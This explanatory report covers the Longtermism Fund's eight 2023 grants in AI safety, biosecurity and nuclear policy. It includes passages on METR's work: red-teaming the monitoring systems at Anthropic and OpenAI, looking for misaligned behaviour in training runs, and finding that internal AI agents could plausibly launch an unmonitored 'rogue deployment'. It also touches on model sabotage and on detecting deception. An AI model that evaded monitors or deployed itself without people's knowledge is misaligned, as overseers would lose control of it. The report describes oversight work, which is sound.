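# The Longtermism Fund's 2023 grants: recipients, amounts and reasons

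## How the fund worked and what it granted in 2023

The Longtermism Fund pooled donations from the public and granted them to organisations trying to prevent global disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which helps donors find charities where their money does the most good, launched the fund on 11 August 2022 with Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors. It became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023, and Longview announced its closure in 2026. By then, more than 2,000 donors had contributed and the fund had granted over $3.5 million, according to Longview's closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*. The eight grants made in 2023 totalled $732,000, about a fifth of that sum.

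The original name comes from longtermism, which Giving What We Can (2022) defined in its August newsletter as the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. The newsletter announced *What We Owe The Future*, a defence of the idea by the philosopher William MacAskill, which came out in the United States five days after the fund opened. Longview argues that every individual counts equally, whenever they live, and that if humanity acts wisely now, almost everyone who will ever live belongs to future generations. It concludes that threats to those generations matter enormously.

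In practice this leads mostly to work on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide harm. The worst are existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The fund's later name better suited donors who want, for example, to prevent a nuclear war but hold no view about the distant future.

### Who did what

GWWC had the idea for the fund because it wanted an option for people who preferred to support larger and more easily understood projects. It asked Longview to choose the grants because of Longview's reputation among organisations that advise donors. This account comes from *Evaluation report* (2023) by Michael Townsend, a GWWC researcher who had worked on the fund's launch.

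Donors gave through GWWC's website. Longview did the research and decided who would get how much. GWWC then wrote the public reports, describing each grant in its own words and adding a sentence or two from Longview on its reasons and the expected use of the money. GWWC therefore wrote most of the report on the August 2023 grants, though it had not chosen them. To assess the fund more impartially, GWWC handed the reporting over to Longview in November 2023.

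### What the fund would pay for

Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, set out two kinds of eligible work. One was reducing existential and catastrophic risks. The other was promoting, improving and implementing key longtermist ideas. Within that scope, the fund would concentrate on organisations that met one or both of two tests:

- The organisation has a compelling and transparent case for its cost-effectiveness, which most donors interested in longtermism will understand.
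- The organisation may benefit from having a large number of donors behind it, where a single funder would serve it less well.

A grant meets the first test, legibility, if someone without specialist knowledge can follow the public case for it. Townsend and his co-authors contrasted such grants with those of the Long-Term Future Fund, an older fund in the same field, which mostly made small and medium grants to very young organisations and individuals, often early-career researchers. The case for those grants can be hard to follow without a good deal of context, and the new fund would leave them to others. For the second test, the launch announcement gave the example of groups that promote longtermist ideas to the public, which might be more effective with democratic funding.

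Because the 2022 wording joined the two tests with "and/or", an organisation could qualify on legibility alone. Longview Philanthropy later presented the tests as two questions and preferred projects to pass both, though according to a still later version of the fund's page, grantees did not always pass the one about diverse funding. Most of the August 2023 grants rest on legibility. In its published reasons for them, GWWC discusses track records, plans and funding gaps, and hardly mentions what many small donors would add.

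The launch announcement also named four organisations that would probably have received money had the fund paid out that day. Two of them, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) and the Council on Strategic Risks, received grants four months later. The other two, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were not among the grantees in either of the first two rounds.

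### From longlist to payment

Longview was already looking for grants on behalf of the wealthy donors it advised, and the fund relied on that work for most of its selection. *Longtermism Fund* (2022), Giving What We Can's report on the first round, estimates that the work took Longview's staff thousands of hours a year.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes the general method as of 2026. Staff begin with a longlist drawn from in-house research and a network of outside experts. For the most promising entries, they list what they would need to know before recommending a grant. They ask about its biggest effects, the premises behind the case, the competence of the people involved and the ways the project might fail or do damage. They also ask what would happen to the project without this money. In a second stage, they answer the open questions, settle the budget and consider concrete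 predictions. Longview recommends the grant if at least two members of staff regard the opportunity as exceptional.

Townsend saw internal documents in 2023 and described how Longview chose between projects at this stage. Staff ranked them in a rough, informal order and funded from the top, while considering whether to save the money or pass an opportunity to another funder. They had no common score or fixed threshold for funding. Longview defended this approach by saying that it made few enough grants to keep track of their relative merits, and that maintaining a formal metric would take time away from finding and assessing grants. Giving What We Can told donors on the fund's page that Longview sometimes relied on its reading of other funders' evaluations.

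One grant, which Townsend described without naming the recipient, shows how thorough the procedure could be. After another funder referred the project to Longview, Longview consulted two independent advisers with technical expertise in the subject, discussed the project with that funder and took references on the people it would be paying. It made part of the funding conditional on performance in the first year. Townsend could follow the reasoning and found no important gaps, but he had no direct experience in the field and had to take most of the key premises on trust.

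Organisations could not apply for grants. When asked about this at the launch, Townsend said the team planned to review the policy within the first year. A project unknown to Longview and its network had no obvious way to be considered.

Longview picked grants that fitted the fund's scope from opportunities it already rated highly. It spread the money over several causes because, Giving What We Can explained, even expert grantmakers do not know whether the next dollar does most good in AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear policy. The split was also meant to give donors a fair picture of how the fund might divide its money in future. GWWC said the policy could change if one cause offered notably and persistently better opportunities, since cost-effectiveness would then probably outweigh variety. This is a reasonable way to run a default option for donors who disagree about causes, but it means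 a grant could be chosen partly because its field needed representing.

The amounts depended on how much the fund held and how much the recipients needed. Once the amounts are set, Longview does due diligence on each organisation's governance, its registration with the relevant regulator and any large changes it has planned. Occasionally the recipient also has to carry out checks on the funder. The two sides then sign a grant agreement before the money is transferred. These steps after the amounts were set caused most of the fund's problems with dates.

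### The first round and the timetable

GWWC announced the first grants on 20 December 2022. There were four, worth $175,000 in all:

- $70,000 for CHAI, a research institute working on AI that stays in line with human values;
- $60,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity group under the biologist Kevin Esvelt;
- $30,000 for the General Longtermism Team at the think tank Rethink Priorities;
- $15,000 for the nuclear weapons policy work of the Council on Strategic Risks.

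The 295 donors of those first months had given just over $175,000, so the round emptied the account almost completely.

Giving What We Can wrote in December that it would pay these grants in January 2023. It withdrew that statement in a footnote to the next report, explaining that it should not have named a month. Due diligence and the grant agreements were still in progress, so the timing was not fully in its control. The footnote does not give the date the recipients were paid.

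The fund also made grants less often than planned. The launch announcement promised grants about once a quarter. Two days later Townsend told a commenter that reports would come each quarter but "likely bi-annually", and by December the plan was a report roughly every six months. The second report came out on 20 August 2023, eight months to the day after the first. A week earlier, a reader had asked under the launch announcement when the next round was due, and Townsend had thanked him for the reminder. The fund completed two rounds in its first year, while the original plan implied about four.

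Giving What We Can's August report, *Longtermism Fund* (2023), opens with an apology for coming out two months later than GWWC would have liked, partly because of delays in disbursing the grants. A change of practice also contributed to the delay. In December GWWC had announced grants before the checks were finished, but in August it waited until all five recipients had passed due diligence and the final agreements were on their way to being signed. Waiting made the report more reliable, though on the day of publication the money was still "in the process of being disbursed".

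### The eight grants of 2023

The August report covers five grants. The other three appear in Longview's 2024 report, which lists them among the grants of 2023.

| Recipient | Cause | Amount | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | AI | $220,000 | August 2023 |
| Harvard University, interpretability research | AI | $110,000 | August 2023 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme | Biosecurity | $100,000 | August 2023 |
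| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Biosecurity | $80,000 | August 2023 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Nuclear | $52,000 | August 2023 |
| FAR.AI | AI | $100,000 | Later in 2023, probably December |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | Biosecurity | $50,000 | Later in 2023, probably December |
| Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | Nuclear | $20,000 | Later in 2023, probably December |
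| **Total** | | **$732,000** | |

ARC Evals, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, tested new AI models for dangerous abilities. The Harvard money went to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who study what happens inside AI models. In biosecurity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative planned a workshop on discouraging states from building biological weapons, and the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics needed help paying a research director. Carnegie's project was about how a conflict might escalate to nuclear war. Of the later recipients, FAR.AI looked for weaknesses in AI systems that outperform people, Blueprint Biosecurity worked on germ-killing ultraviolet light, and the researchers at Brown and Oregon studied bias in nuclear decisions.

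The December date for these last three grants is an inference. Granted AI, a site that collects grant listings, has a copy of an older version of the fund's page, which links to a "December 2023 Grants Report" next to the August one. The label could be a mistake for December 2022, since that report is missing from the same list. The "full list" that Giving What We Can still had on its website in May 2024 ends with the August round and doesn't include the three grants. That fits grants made at the end of the year, after it had handed over the reporting.

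By August 2023, 598 donors had given the fund "over $750,000" since its launch. The first two rounds of grants totaled $737,000, or about 98% of $750,000. Unless donations were well above $750,000, most of the $170,000 for the later grants must have come from donations that arrived after the August report.

These figures also suggest that Longview kept almost nothing in reserve. About $575,000 came in between the two reports, and the August round used $562,000 of it. Over the same eight months, the number of donors doubled and the total they had given more than quadrupled, so the average per donor rose from about $590 to about $1,250. GWWC published only the totals, and a few large gifts could account for much of the rise.

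In August, 59% of the money went to AI, 32% to biosecurity and 9% to nuclear policy. The three later grants barely changed this split. Over the whole year, AI received $430,000 (59%), biosecurity $230,000 (31%) and nuclear policy $72,000 (10%). In the first round, 40% had gone to AI and 17% to Rethink Priorities' general research. That research was the only grant of the first two rounds that GWWC filed under promoting and improving longtermist ideas, the second half of the fund's scope. Nothing went to that half in 2023, and AI's share rose by roughly the 17 percentage points that the research had received. Longview published no target percentages, so the steady split within 2023 may be policy or chance. With eight grants, one decision can change these percentages a lot, and ARC Evals received 30% of the year's money.

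The amounts in the table are only the fund's own contributions. Longview Philanthropy marked five of the eight projects (ARC Evals, Harvard, Carnegie, Blueprint Biosecurity, and Brown with Oregon) as having also received money from its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or from a partner acting on its recommendation. For example, the $20,000 for the study of nuclear decisions was part of a larger sum. Longview did not mark the projects at FAR.AI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative or the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics this way.

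## The AI grants: model evaluations, interpretability and robustness

The fund made three AI grants in 2023, to ARC Evals, Harvard and FAR.AI. They paid for different ways of finding out how an AI system might go wrong.

### ARC Evals and the case for testing models

Companies train an AI model on a great deal of data rather than programming each ability, so they have to find out by experiment what it has learned. A capability evaluation is one such experiment. Evaluators give the model a task, often with tools such as a computer on which it can run programs, and record how much it completes. OpenAI arranged outside tests of its 2025 model GPT-5 that covered deception, offensive hacking, planning for laboratory biology and long stretches of independent work.

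A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may only have been given poor instructions or too few tools. Evaluators therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. Without it, a company could mistake the result of a weak test for evidence that a model is safe.

Giving What We Can presented ARC Evals as part of a two-step plan. Before a company releases a large new system, someone assesses whether the system is capable of potentially catastrophic activities. If it is, the company must provide strong guarantees that the system will not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the assessment. GWWC nevertheless classed the grant as AI governance, which makes sense because test results only protect people if a company policy or a law requires someone to act on them.

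Longview recommended the $220,000 grant because it thought ARC Evals had a strong plan for contributing to AI governance and had made promising early progress. That progress was largely in getting access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic had let ARC Evals test GPT-4 and Claude for certain dangerous abilities before release. This was good evidence that leading companies would let a small outside group test their models, but weaker evidence for the plan as a whole. GWWC's account includes no findings from the tests and no release that a company delayed or changed in response.

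GWWC estimated that ARC Evals would need funding "on the order of millions of dollars" over the following 18 months. The $220,000 grant would cover 11% of a $2 million need, or about 4% of a $5 million one. Over 18 months, it comes to about $12,000 a month, perhaps enough for one researcher. Longview expected the money to go mainly to staff, and possibly to computing if the rest of the fundraising went well.

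### From ARC Evals to METR

On 19 September 2023, a month after GWWC published its report, ARC Evals announced that it would leave the Alignment Research Center. In December it became an independent nonprofit and renamed itself METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to its log of updates.

Longview Philanthropy later summed up the result of the grant as "Automated AI evaluations". Once evaluators have turned a task into software that a computer can run and score, they can repeat the test on each new model with little extra work. METR was doing a lot of this software work at the time. In December 2023 it offered a bounty for tasks that would measure how well AI agents work on their own, and asked for detailed specifications and well-tested implementations as well as ideas. In May 2024 it was recruiting engineers for new evaluations of AI research and development.

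Over the same period METR seems to have assessed few new models, or none. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, then none until GPT-4o in August 2024. It lists 13 more in the following two years or so, ending with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did three of the 13, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement. The 2023 grant probably helped build tests that METR used later, though it can only have covered a small part of the cost.

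METR also did work outside the half of the plan that GWWC had described as its main work. In September 2023 it set out the basic components of responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance what safeguards it will need once its models reach a given level of ability. By February 2025 METR was keeping a list of published safety policies from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These policies are the closest thing to the "strong guarantees" of the original plan, although companies write their own and can change them.

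In January 2025, METR argued that testing models before public release was not an adequate framework for managing the risk, because a model can be dangerous before then. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a test just before release would come too late if such a model had already sabotaged research or been stolen. GWWC had explained the grant to donors in terms of pre-release testing, so METR's change of view weakens that simple public case. It doesn't make the 2023 grant a mistake, since tests written for one purpose can serve another.

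By 2026 METR was examining whole companies as well as single models. The companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers). They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

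The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports the finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. This is a claim about what could have happened, and tests of a single model before its release would not have been designed to establish it.

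The older kind of evaluation had problems too. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon suite, which rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR warned that the result depended heavily on its staff's judgements in the analysis. It had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

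### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 both companies gave METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories. SecureBio, a grantee from the fund's first round, is another of Anthropic's outside evaluators.

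An assessment that METR published three weeks later illustrates the value of such access. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. Readers therefore still had to take the matter on trust, though no longer from Anthropic alone.

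Whether METR deserves that much trust is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The best evidence on its independence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre shared with some of them. Gyges noted that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

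METR has some financial independence. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It therefore depends on donors, and in August 2026 it reported donor commitments of around $71 million over six months. Its authority is less clear. A bank examiner is backed by the state, while METR can publish a damning report but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic promised not to veto publication. That promise protects METR's ability to embarrass the company, which for now is most of the power METR has.

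OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named METR as one of four assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI plans for METR to carry out two assessments (the plan is quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In one, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring logs.

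The other assessment, on which the two sides had only a preliminary agreement, will test the monitors meant to catch misbehaving agents. METR had already done similar work at both companies. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood Research employee, which also found new vulnerabilities. These are the most concrete results in METR's recent record, because the companies can fix the vulnerabilities.

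Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said that the programme fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

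Longview's judgement that ARC Evals, now METR, was promising has held up very well. Very little of METR's present standing can be due to the fund's $220,000, since the 2026 commitments alone were more than 300 times as large.

### Harvard: looking inside the model

A capability evaluation shows what a model does under test but not why, and the model might behave differently in conditions the testers never tried. Interpretability researchers try to fill that gap by studying the model's internal workings. A neural network turns its input into an answer through a long series of calculations, using numbers set during training. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers and still not know which ones matter for a given answer or what they represent.

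The Harvard grant supported mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what particular parts of a network do. According to Granted AI's copy of the grant description, the researchers would continue their work on locating specific concepts and facts within a network. One common method is to give a model a list of true and false statements, record its internal activity and check whether some pattern reliably separates the true ones from the false. If researchers find such a pattern, they can alter it to see whether the model's answers change, since a network may carry information that it never uses.

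Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas were to spend most of the $110,000 on a computing cluster and on hiring graduate students or possibly postdoctoral fellows. Interpretability researchers need machines on which they can run models and examine their internal activity, which they can't see by sending questions to a commercial chatbot.

Longview based its recommendation on "excellent reviews of their prior work", and GWWC added that both researchers had excellent references from other experts. GWWC did not name the experts or the work they had praised. Donors could follow the general argument that understanding AI systems should help to make them safe, but they could not judge from the report whether this laboratory was a better choice than another. Relying on specialists is a sensible way to choose between research groups, but the fund wanted its donors to understand the case for each grant,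 and the case for this one was among the less clear that year.

Longview later summarized the result as "Investigated LLMs' beliefs and guardrails", which gives the subjects studied but no finding. LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Their "beliefs" are presumably what they represent internally as true, which may differ from their answers to users. Guardrails are the limits that make them refuse certain requests. Both subjects bear on safety. If researchers could reliably tell when a model's answer differs from what it represents as true, they could detect deception without relying on the model's account of itself.

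Companies have since begun to bring in outside interpretability researchers. Under OpenAI's programme of November 2026, staff of the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and find faults in them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, since the main audience for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

### FAR.AI: beating superhuman programs

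FAR.AI's $100,000 grant came after GWWC had written its August report. Longview summarised the result as "Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI", which almost certainly refers to FAR.AI's research on programs that play the board game Go. The best of these programs are far stronger than any human player, but *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* describes FAR.AI's discovery that amateurs can beat them by exploiting a blind spot that human players don't have.

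This is an example of an adversarial attack, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. In Go, the input is the attacker's sequence of moves. The attacker doesn't need to be good at the game overall, only to steer play towards positions that the program misjudges. A program's rating reflects its results against opponents who are trying to play well. If none of them head for those positions, the program can win any number of games without the flaw being exposed.

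The finding matters outside Go because AI developers also tend to measure their systems on ordinary cases. An average score is a reasonable guide to how a product will work for ordinary users, but a poor guide to how well a safeguard will resist an attacker, who can look for the one case that works and then use it repeatedly. METR's staff took the same approach when they attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI.

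In 2024, FAR.AI tried two ways to remove the blind spot. One was adversarial training, in which developers collect successful attacks and train the program on them until it responds correctly. The other was to build the program on a different network design, in case the original design caused the weakness. After either repair, researchers have to attack the program afresh, because a new attacker may find another route once the known one is closed.

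In its summary, Longview credits the grant with finding vulnerabilities, but the money probably didn't pay for the original discovery, which FAR.AI dates to 2023, because the grant came only towards the end of that year. It more likely supported the follow-up work on defences, or related research. In 2024 FAR.AI also studied whether making language models larger, which had greatly improved their abilities, would also make them harder to attack. The Go programs are a reason to doubt that it would, since they had reached superhuman strength and still had the blind spot.

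## The biosecurity and nuclear grants

The fund's other five grants of 2023 paid for expert workshops, laboratory experiments, a survey and part of an administrator's salary. This help was less direct than the work the AI grants funded because researchers can't create a pandemic or a nuclear war to study, unlike AI systems, which they can run as often as they like.

### NTI: discouraging biological weapons

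The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government can hide a weapons programme among ordinary medical research because the two use much of the same equipment. NTI | bio, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), had published a paper on addressing this problem by shaping governments' intentions so that fewer of them want such weapons.

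Most of the fund's $100,000 was for a workshop where leading experts would draw up recommendations and a research agenda on how to do this, and a smaller part would cover staff time. Longview thought this was probably NTI | bio's most promising unfunded work, and it cited NTI's record of running similar projects. According to its *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, Giving What We Can once recommended the whole programme to donors, based on an evaluation by the charity adviser Founders Pledge.

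Shortly before Giving What We Can (GWWC) announced the grant, the charity analysts SoGive published a post about NTI's funding reserves. Large reserves may lead donors to ask why they should fund work that an organisation could pay for itself. GWWC replied in a footnote that the fund had restricted its grant to work that was unlikely to go ahead otherwise. It said SoGive's post was therefore "not directly relevant" to the merit of the grant, and that the fund took no view on the post's content.

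The restriction settles less than the footnote implies, because it controls only how NTI spends the fund's $100,000. The question about reserves concerns what NTI would have done with its own money if the fund had refused. If NTI would have paid for the workshop from reserves, it could spend the whole grant on the workshop as promised and still have $100,000 more in reserve than it would have had without the grant.

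The reply's stronger claim is that the workshop probably wouldn't have happened without the grant. This can be true even of a rich organisation, because charities keep reserves for bad years and a board may sensibly refuse to spend them on a project outside its existing plans. But the more money NTI had to spare, the less likely it seems that it would have dropped promising work for want of $100,000. Longview may have had a good answer from NTI in private, but the footnote gives donors nothing they can check, such as NTI's policy on reserves or an earlier decision to shelve the workshop.

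NTI also had a much larger backer, Open Philanthropy, which had supported it in December 2021 and later recommended a grant of $7,831,500 over three years. One stated purpose of that grant was to strengthen the global regime against biological weapons. If NTI had the money by August 2023, the workshop would have cost about 1.3% of it. NTI may already have committed the money elsewhere, but the overlap in purpose makes the funding gap harder to accept without evidence.

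Longview Philanthropy later summarised the result as "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention", which is a large claim for one workshop. NTI did have a negotiation to influence, because the treaty's members had agreed in December 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening it. But Longview's one-line summary includes no example of a proposal that delegates took up or a government that changed its position, either of which would be good evidence of influence. From that summary alone, a donor can credit the grant with a workshop but not with a change to the treaty.

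### CCDD: paying for an administrator

The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics (CCDD) at Harvard estimates how diseases spread, studies how to run vaccine trials and trains epidemiologists. During the COVID-19 pandemic it published early research on the potential value of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Its director, Marc Lipsitch, was spending about a quarter of his time advising the US government's centre for forecasting outbreaks, which he had helped to found.

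The fund's $80,000 went towards the salary of Laurie Coe, CCDD's Director of Research and Administration. CCDD had told Longview that it would struggle to find the money elsewhere. Most of its income came from the US government and large foundations, which generally restricted their grants to direct research.

Funders have understandable reasons for favouring research projects over administration. A research proposal describes a question, a method and the people who will do the work, so a funder can compare it with others. An administrator's work is spread over every project, so no single funder has much reason to pay for it. Federal grants usually include a payment for overheads, but that goes to the university, which also has buildings and central offices to run. A research centre can therefore have plenty of money for studies but very little for an administrator to support them.

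Longview called the post a "force multiplier", meaning that it would help everyone else at the centre achieve more. For example, if a good research director saved each of 20 scientists two hours in a 40-hour week, the centre would gain the equivalent of one more scientist. This argument holds only if the scientists' work is valuable and the director saves them a lot of time. GWWC gave donors evidence that the work was valuable and said that Longview had reviewed CCDD's work several times over the years, but it gave no figures for how much time a director would save.

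CCDD had at least one other philanthropic supporter. Open Philanthropy lists a $190,000 grant to the centre, but that money may have paid for research rather than Coe's salary.

Longview summarises the result as "Supplemented research funding for GCBRs" (global catastrophic biological risks), which describes the payment, not its effects. A better test would be whether the centre's scientists got more done, or whether CCDD later found permanent funding for the post.

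CCDD's reliance on federal money became a serious weakness in 2025, when the US government cut off most of Harvard's federal research grants. A federal judge ruled that September that the cuts were unlawful. Private money for a core post is especially useful to a centre in this position because it doesn't disappear with a research grant, but an administrator can do less good if the scientists have lost their projects.

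### Blueprint Biosecurity: germicidal light

Hospitals and laboratories have long used ultraviolet light to kill germs, but the usual kind can burn skin and eyes, so people have to stay out of the beam. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of a shorter wavelength that appears to be much safer. If it is, lamps could continuously disinfect the air in occupied rooms, whatever the germ and even before a vaccine exists.

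The fund gave $50,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, which was commissioning experiments on the technology from outside researchers. Longview Philanthropy describes the scientific questions in unusual detail. Its description doesn't give the amount or name the fund, but an older version of the fund's page, copied by Granted AI, describes the same project in nearly the same words.

Far-UVC is less worrying for skin than for eyes, because the skin's outer layers absorb most of it and the cells there have no nucleus and so no DNA to damage. Researchers know much less about its effects on eyes, and the US occupational limit for eyes is about a third of the limit for skin. Some people have reported discomfort above certain levels, without signs of lasting harm. The main concern is photokeratitis, a painful but temporary condition of the cornea that badly installed lamps emitting other types of ultraviolet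 light have caused. In its first request for proposals, Blueprint asked researchers to find out at what level irritation begins, how quickly it passes and what causes it.

Far-UVC also turns some of the oxygen and water in a room's air into ozone and hydroxyl radicals, which react with vapours such as limonene, the source of the lemon smell in many cleaning products. These reactions produce fine particles that can harm the lungs. Nobody had good figures for how much this matters in real rooms. According to Longview, every estimate of the health effects of extra indoor ozone ultimately relied on a single 2016 paper about outdoor ozone.

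Safety limits affect how well far-UVC lamps work, because brighter lamps inactivate more germs. A limit set too low would reduce protection unnecessarily, while one set too high could hurt people, so Longview wanted limits as high as is safe. Even then, far-UVC might not slow the worst pandemics enough to justify the effort. The lamps were also too expensive for a large share of indoor spaces, and Longview expected companies to do most of the work of making them cheaper.

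Longview backed Blueprint because it thought the group might be the best placed in the world to get the right experiments done. It had read some of Blueprint's internal notes and found them the most informative material available on some of the questions. The case for this grant is one of the more persuasive among the 2023 grants because a donor can see what researchers don't know, how an experiment could help and what might still go wrong.

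Longview's summary of results says that the grant "Catalysed Project AIR, a plan for Far-UVC". A plan is a reasonable early result for $50,000, but it doesn't answer the questions about far-UVC's effects on eyes and air. The fund also shares the credit with the project's other backers. Blueprint soon attracted much larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $900,000 in general support for 2024.

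### Carnegie: how a crisis becomes a nuclear war

An escalation pathway is a series of steps by which a limited crisis becomes a nuclear war. Experts disagree about which steps are likely, and their guesses can affect policy. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious. He said such fears were partly why the United States had hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

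The fund contributed $52,000 to a project on these pathways by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. James Acton and Jamie Kwong were to run workshops, publish a report and brief officials. Longview was impressed by the team's record of producing analysis that policymakers take seriously. According to Giving What We Can's *Grant to the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment*, Longview also expected the workshops to produce "unique, actionable recommendations".

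The result was Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which Kwong and Acton wrote with Anna Bartoux. They held three one-day workshops in 2024, on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists and forecasters with strong records. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. The participants then estimated the chance of moving between the levels of a six-step ladder:

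0. the initial crisis;
1. 100 additional deaths;
2. an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces;
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region;
4. nuclear use by the United States;
5. nuclear use by the adversary against a US state.

They had to estimate the chance of each move from one level to the next, and could add jumps, such as from level 0 straight to level 5. The researchers then multiplied the probabilities of the steps in a pathway to find the probability of the whole pathway, so modest disagreements about each step became very large ones about the result. For example, giving each of the five steps a 10% chance puts the chance of reaching the top at 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1% puts it at 1 in 10 billion.

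Participants' actual estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war in one of the China crises differed by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 1 followed by 20 zeros. If the crisis happened once every second, all-out war would take about 11 seconds to occur by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe by another's.

Some of this spread has no practical meaning. A person who writes 1 in 10 billion and one who writes 1 in a quadrillion are both saying that it won't happen. But the Carnegie Endowment argued that many other differences were real, and they were large enough to prevent any statistically significant comparison of the danger from North Korea, Russia and China. Expertise didn't explain these differences, since the forecasters and the subject specialists didn't consistently disagree with each other.

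The participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate to all-out war. For each crisis, they picked between five and eight different pathways as the most likely. In discussion, most of them stressed how uncertain escalation was, but their estimates implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would come about through the pathway they had picked, so at least some of them must have been far too confident.

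Longview's summary, "Revealed escalation risks are highly uncertain", is therefore accurate. This was already partly known. In March 2022, eight strong forecasters disagreed by about seven orders of magnitude over the risk of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month. Carnegie showed that experts still disagree widely when they consider specific crises step by step, and looked for the points at which they disagree.

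The project did less well on recommendations, falling short of what Longview had predicted. The researchers calculated which step each participant should most want to make less likely and asked for a practical way to do it. These steps were usually near the top of the ladder, after someone had already used a nuclear weapon, and participants often struggled to think of anything. The researchers concluded that people probably offered the same ideas they would have had before the exercise.

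Participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance that it would do so before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Governments have experience of nuclear alerts, unlike nuclear exchanges, so preventing early alerts is a more tractable problem. Carnegie also released the crises and assumptions, so another group could reuse them to test whether the results hold up.

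Forecasters still publish single figures. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) put the baseline risk of nuclear conflict between the two countries at 1.3%. That figure covers the period to 2030, while Carnegie's concern a crisis already under way, so they can't be compared directly. Given Carnegie's results, it would still be useful to know how widely the individual forecasts behind the 1.3% varied.

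### Brown and Oregon: bias in nuclear decisions

The fund's smallest grant of 2023, $20,000, supported work by psychologists and political scientists, led by Paul Slovic of the Oregon Research Institute and Rose McDermott of Brown University. Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders to weigh the consequences of a war and decide against it, and these researchers doubt that people can do this reliably.

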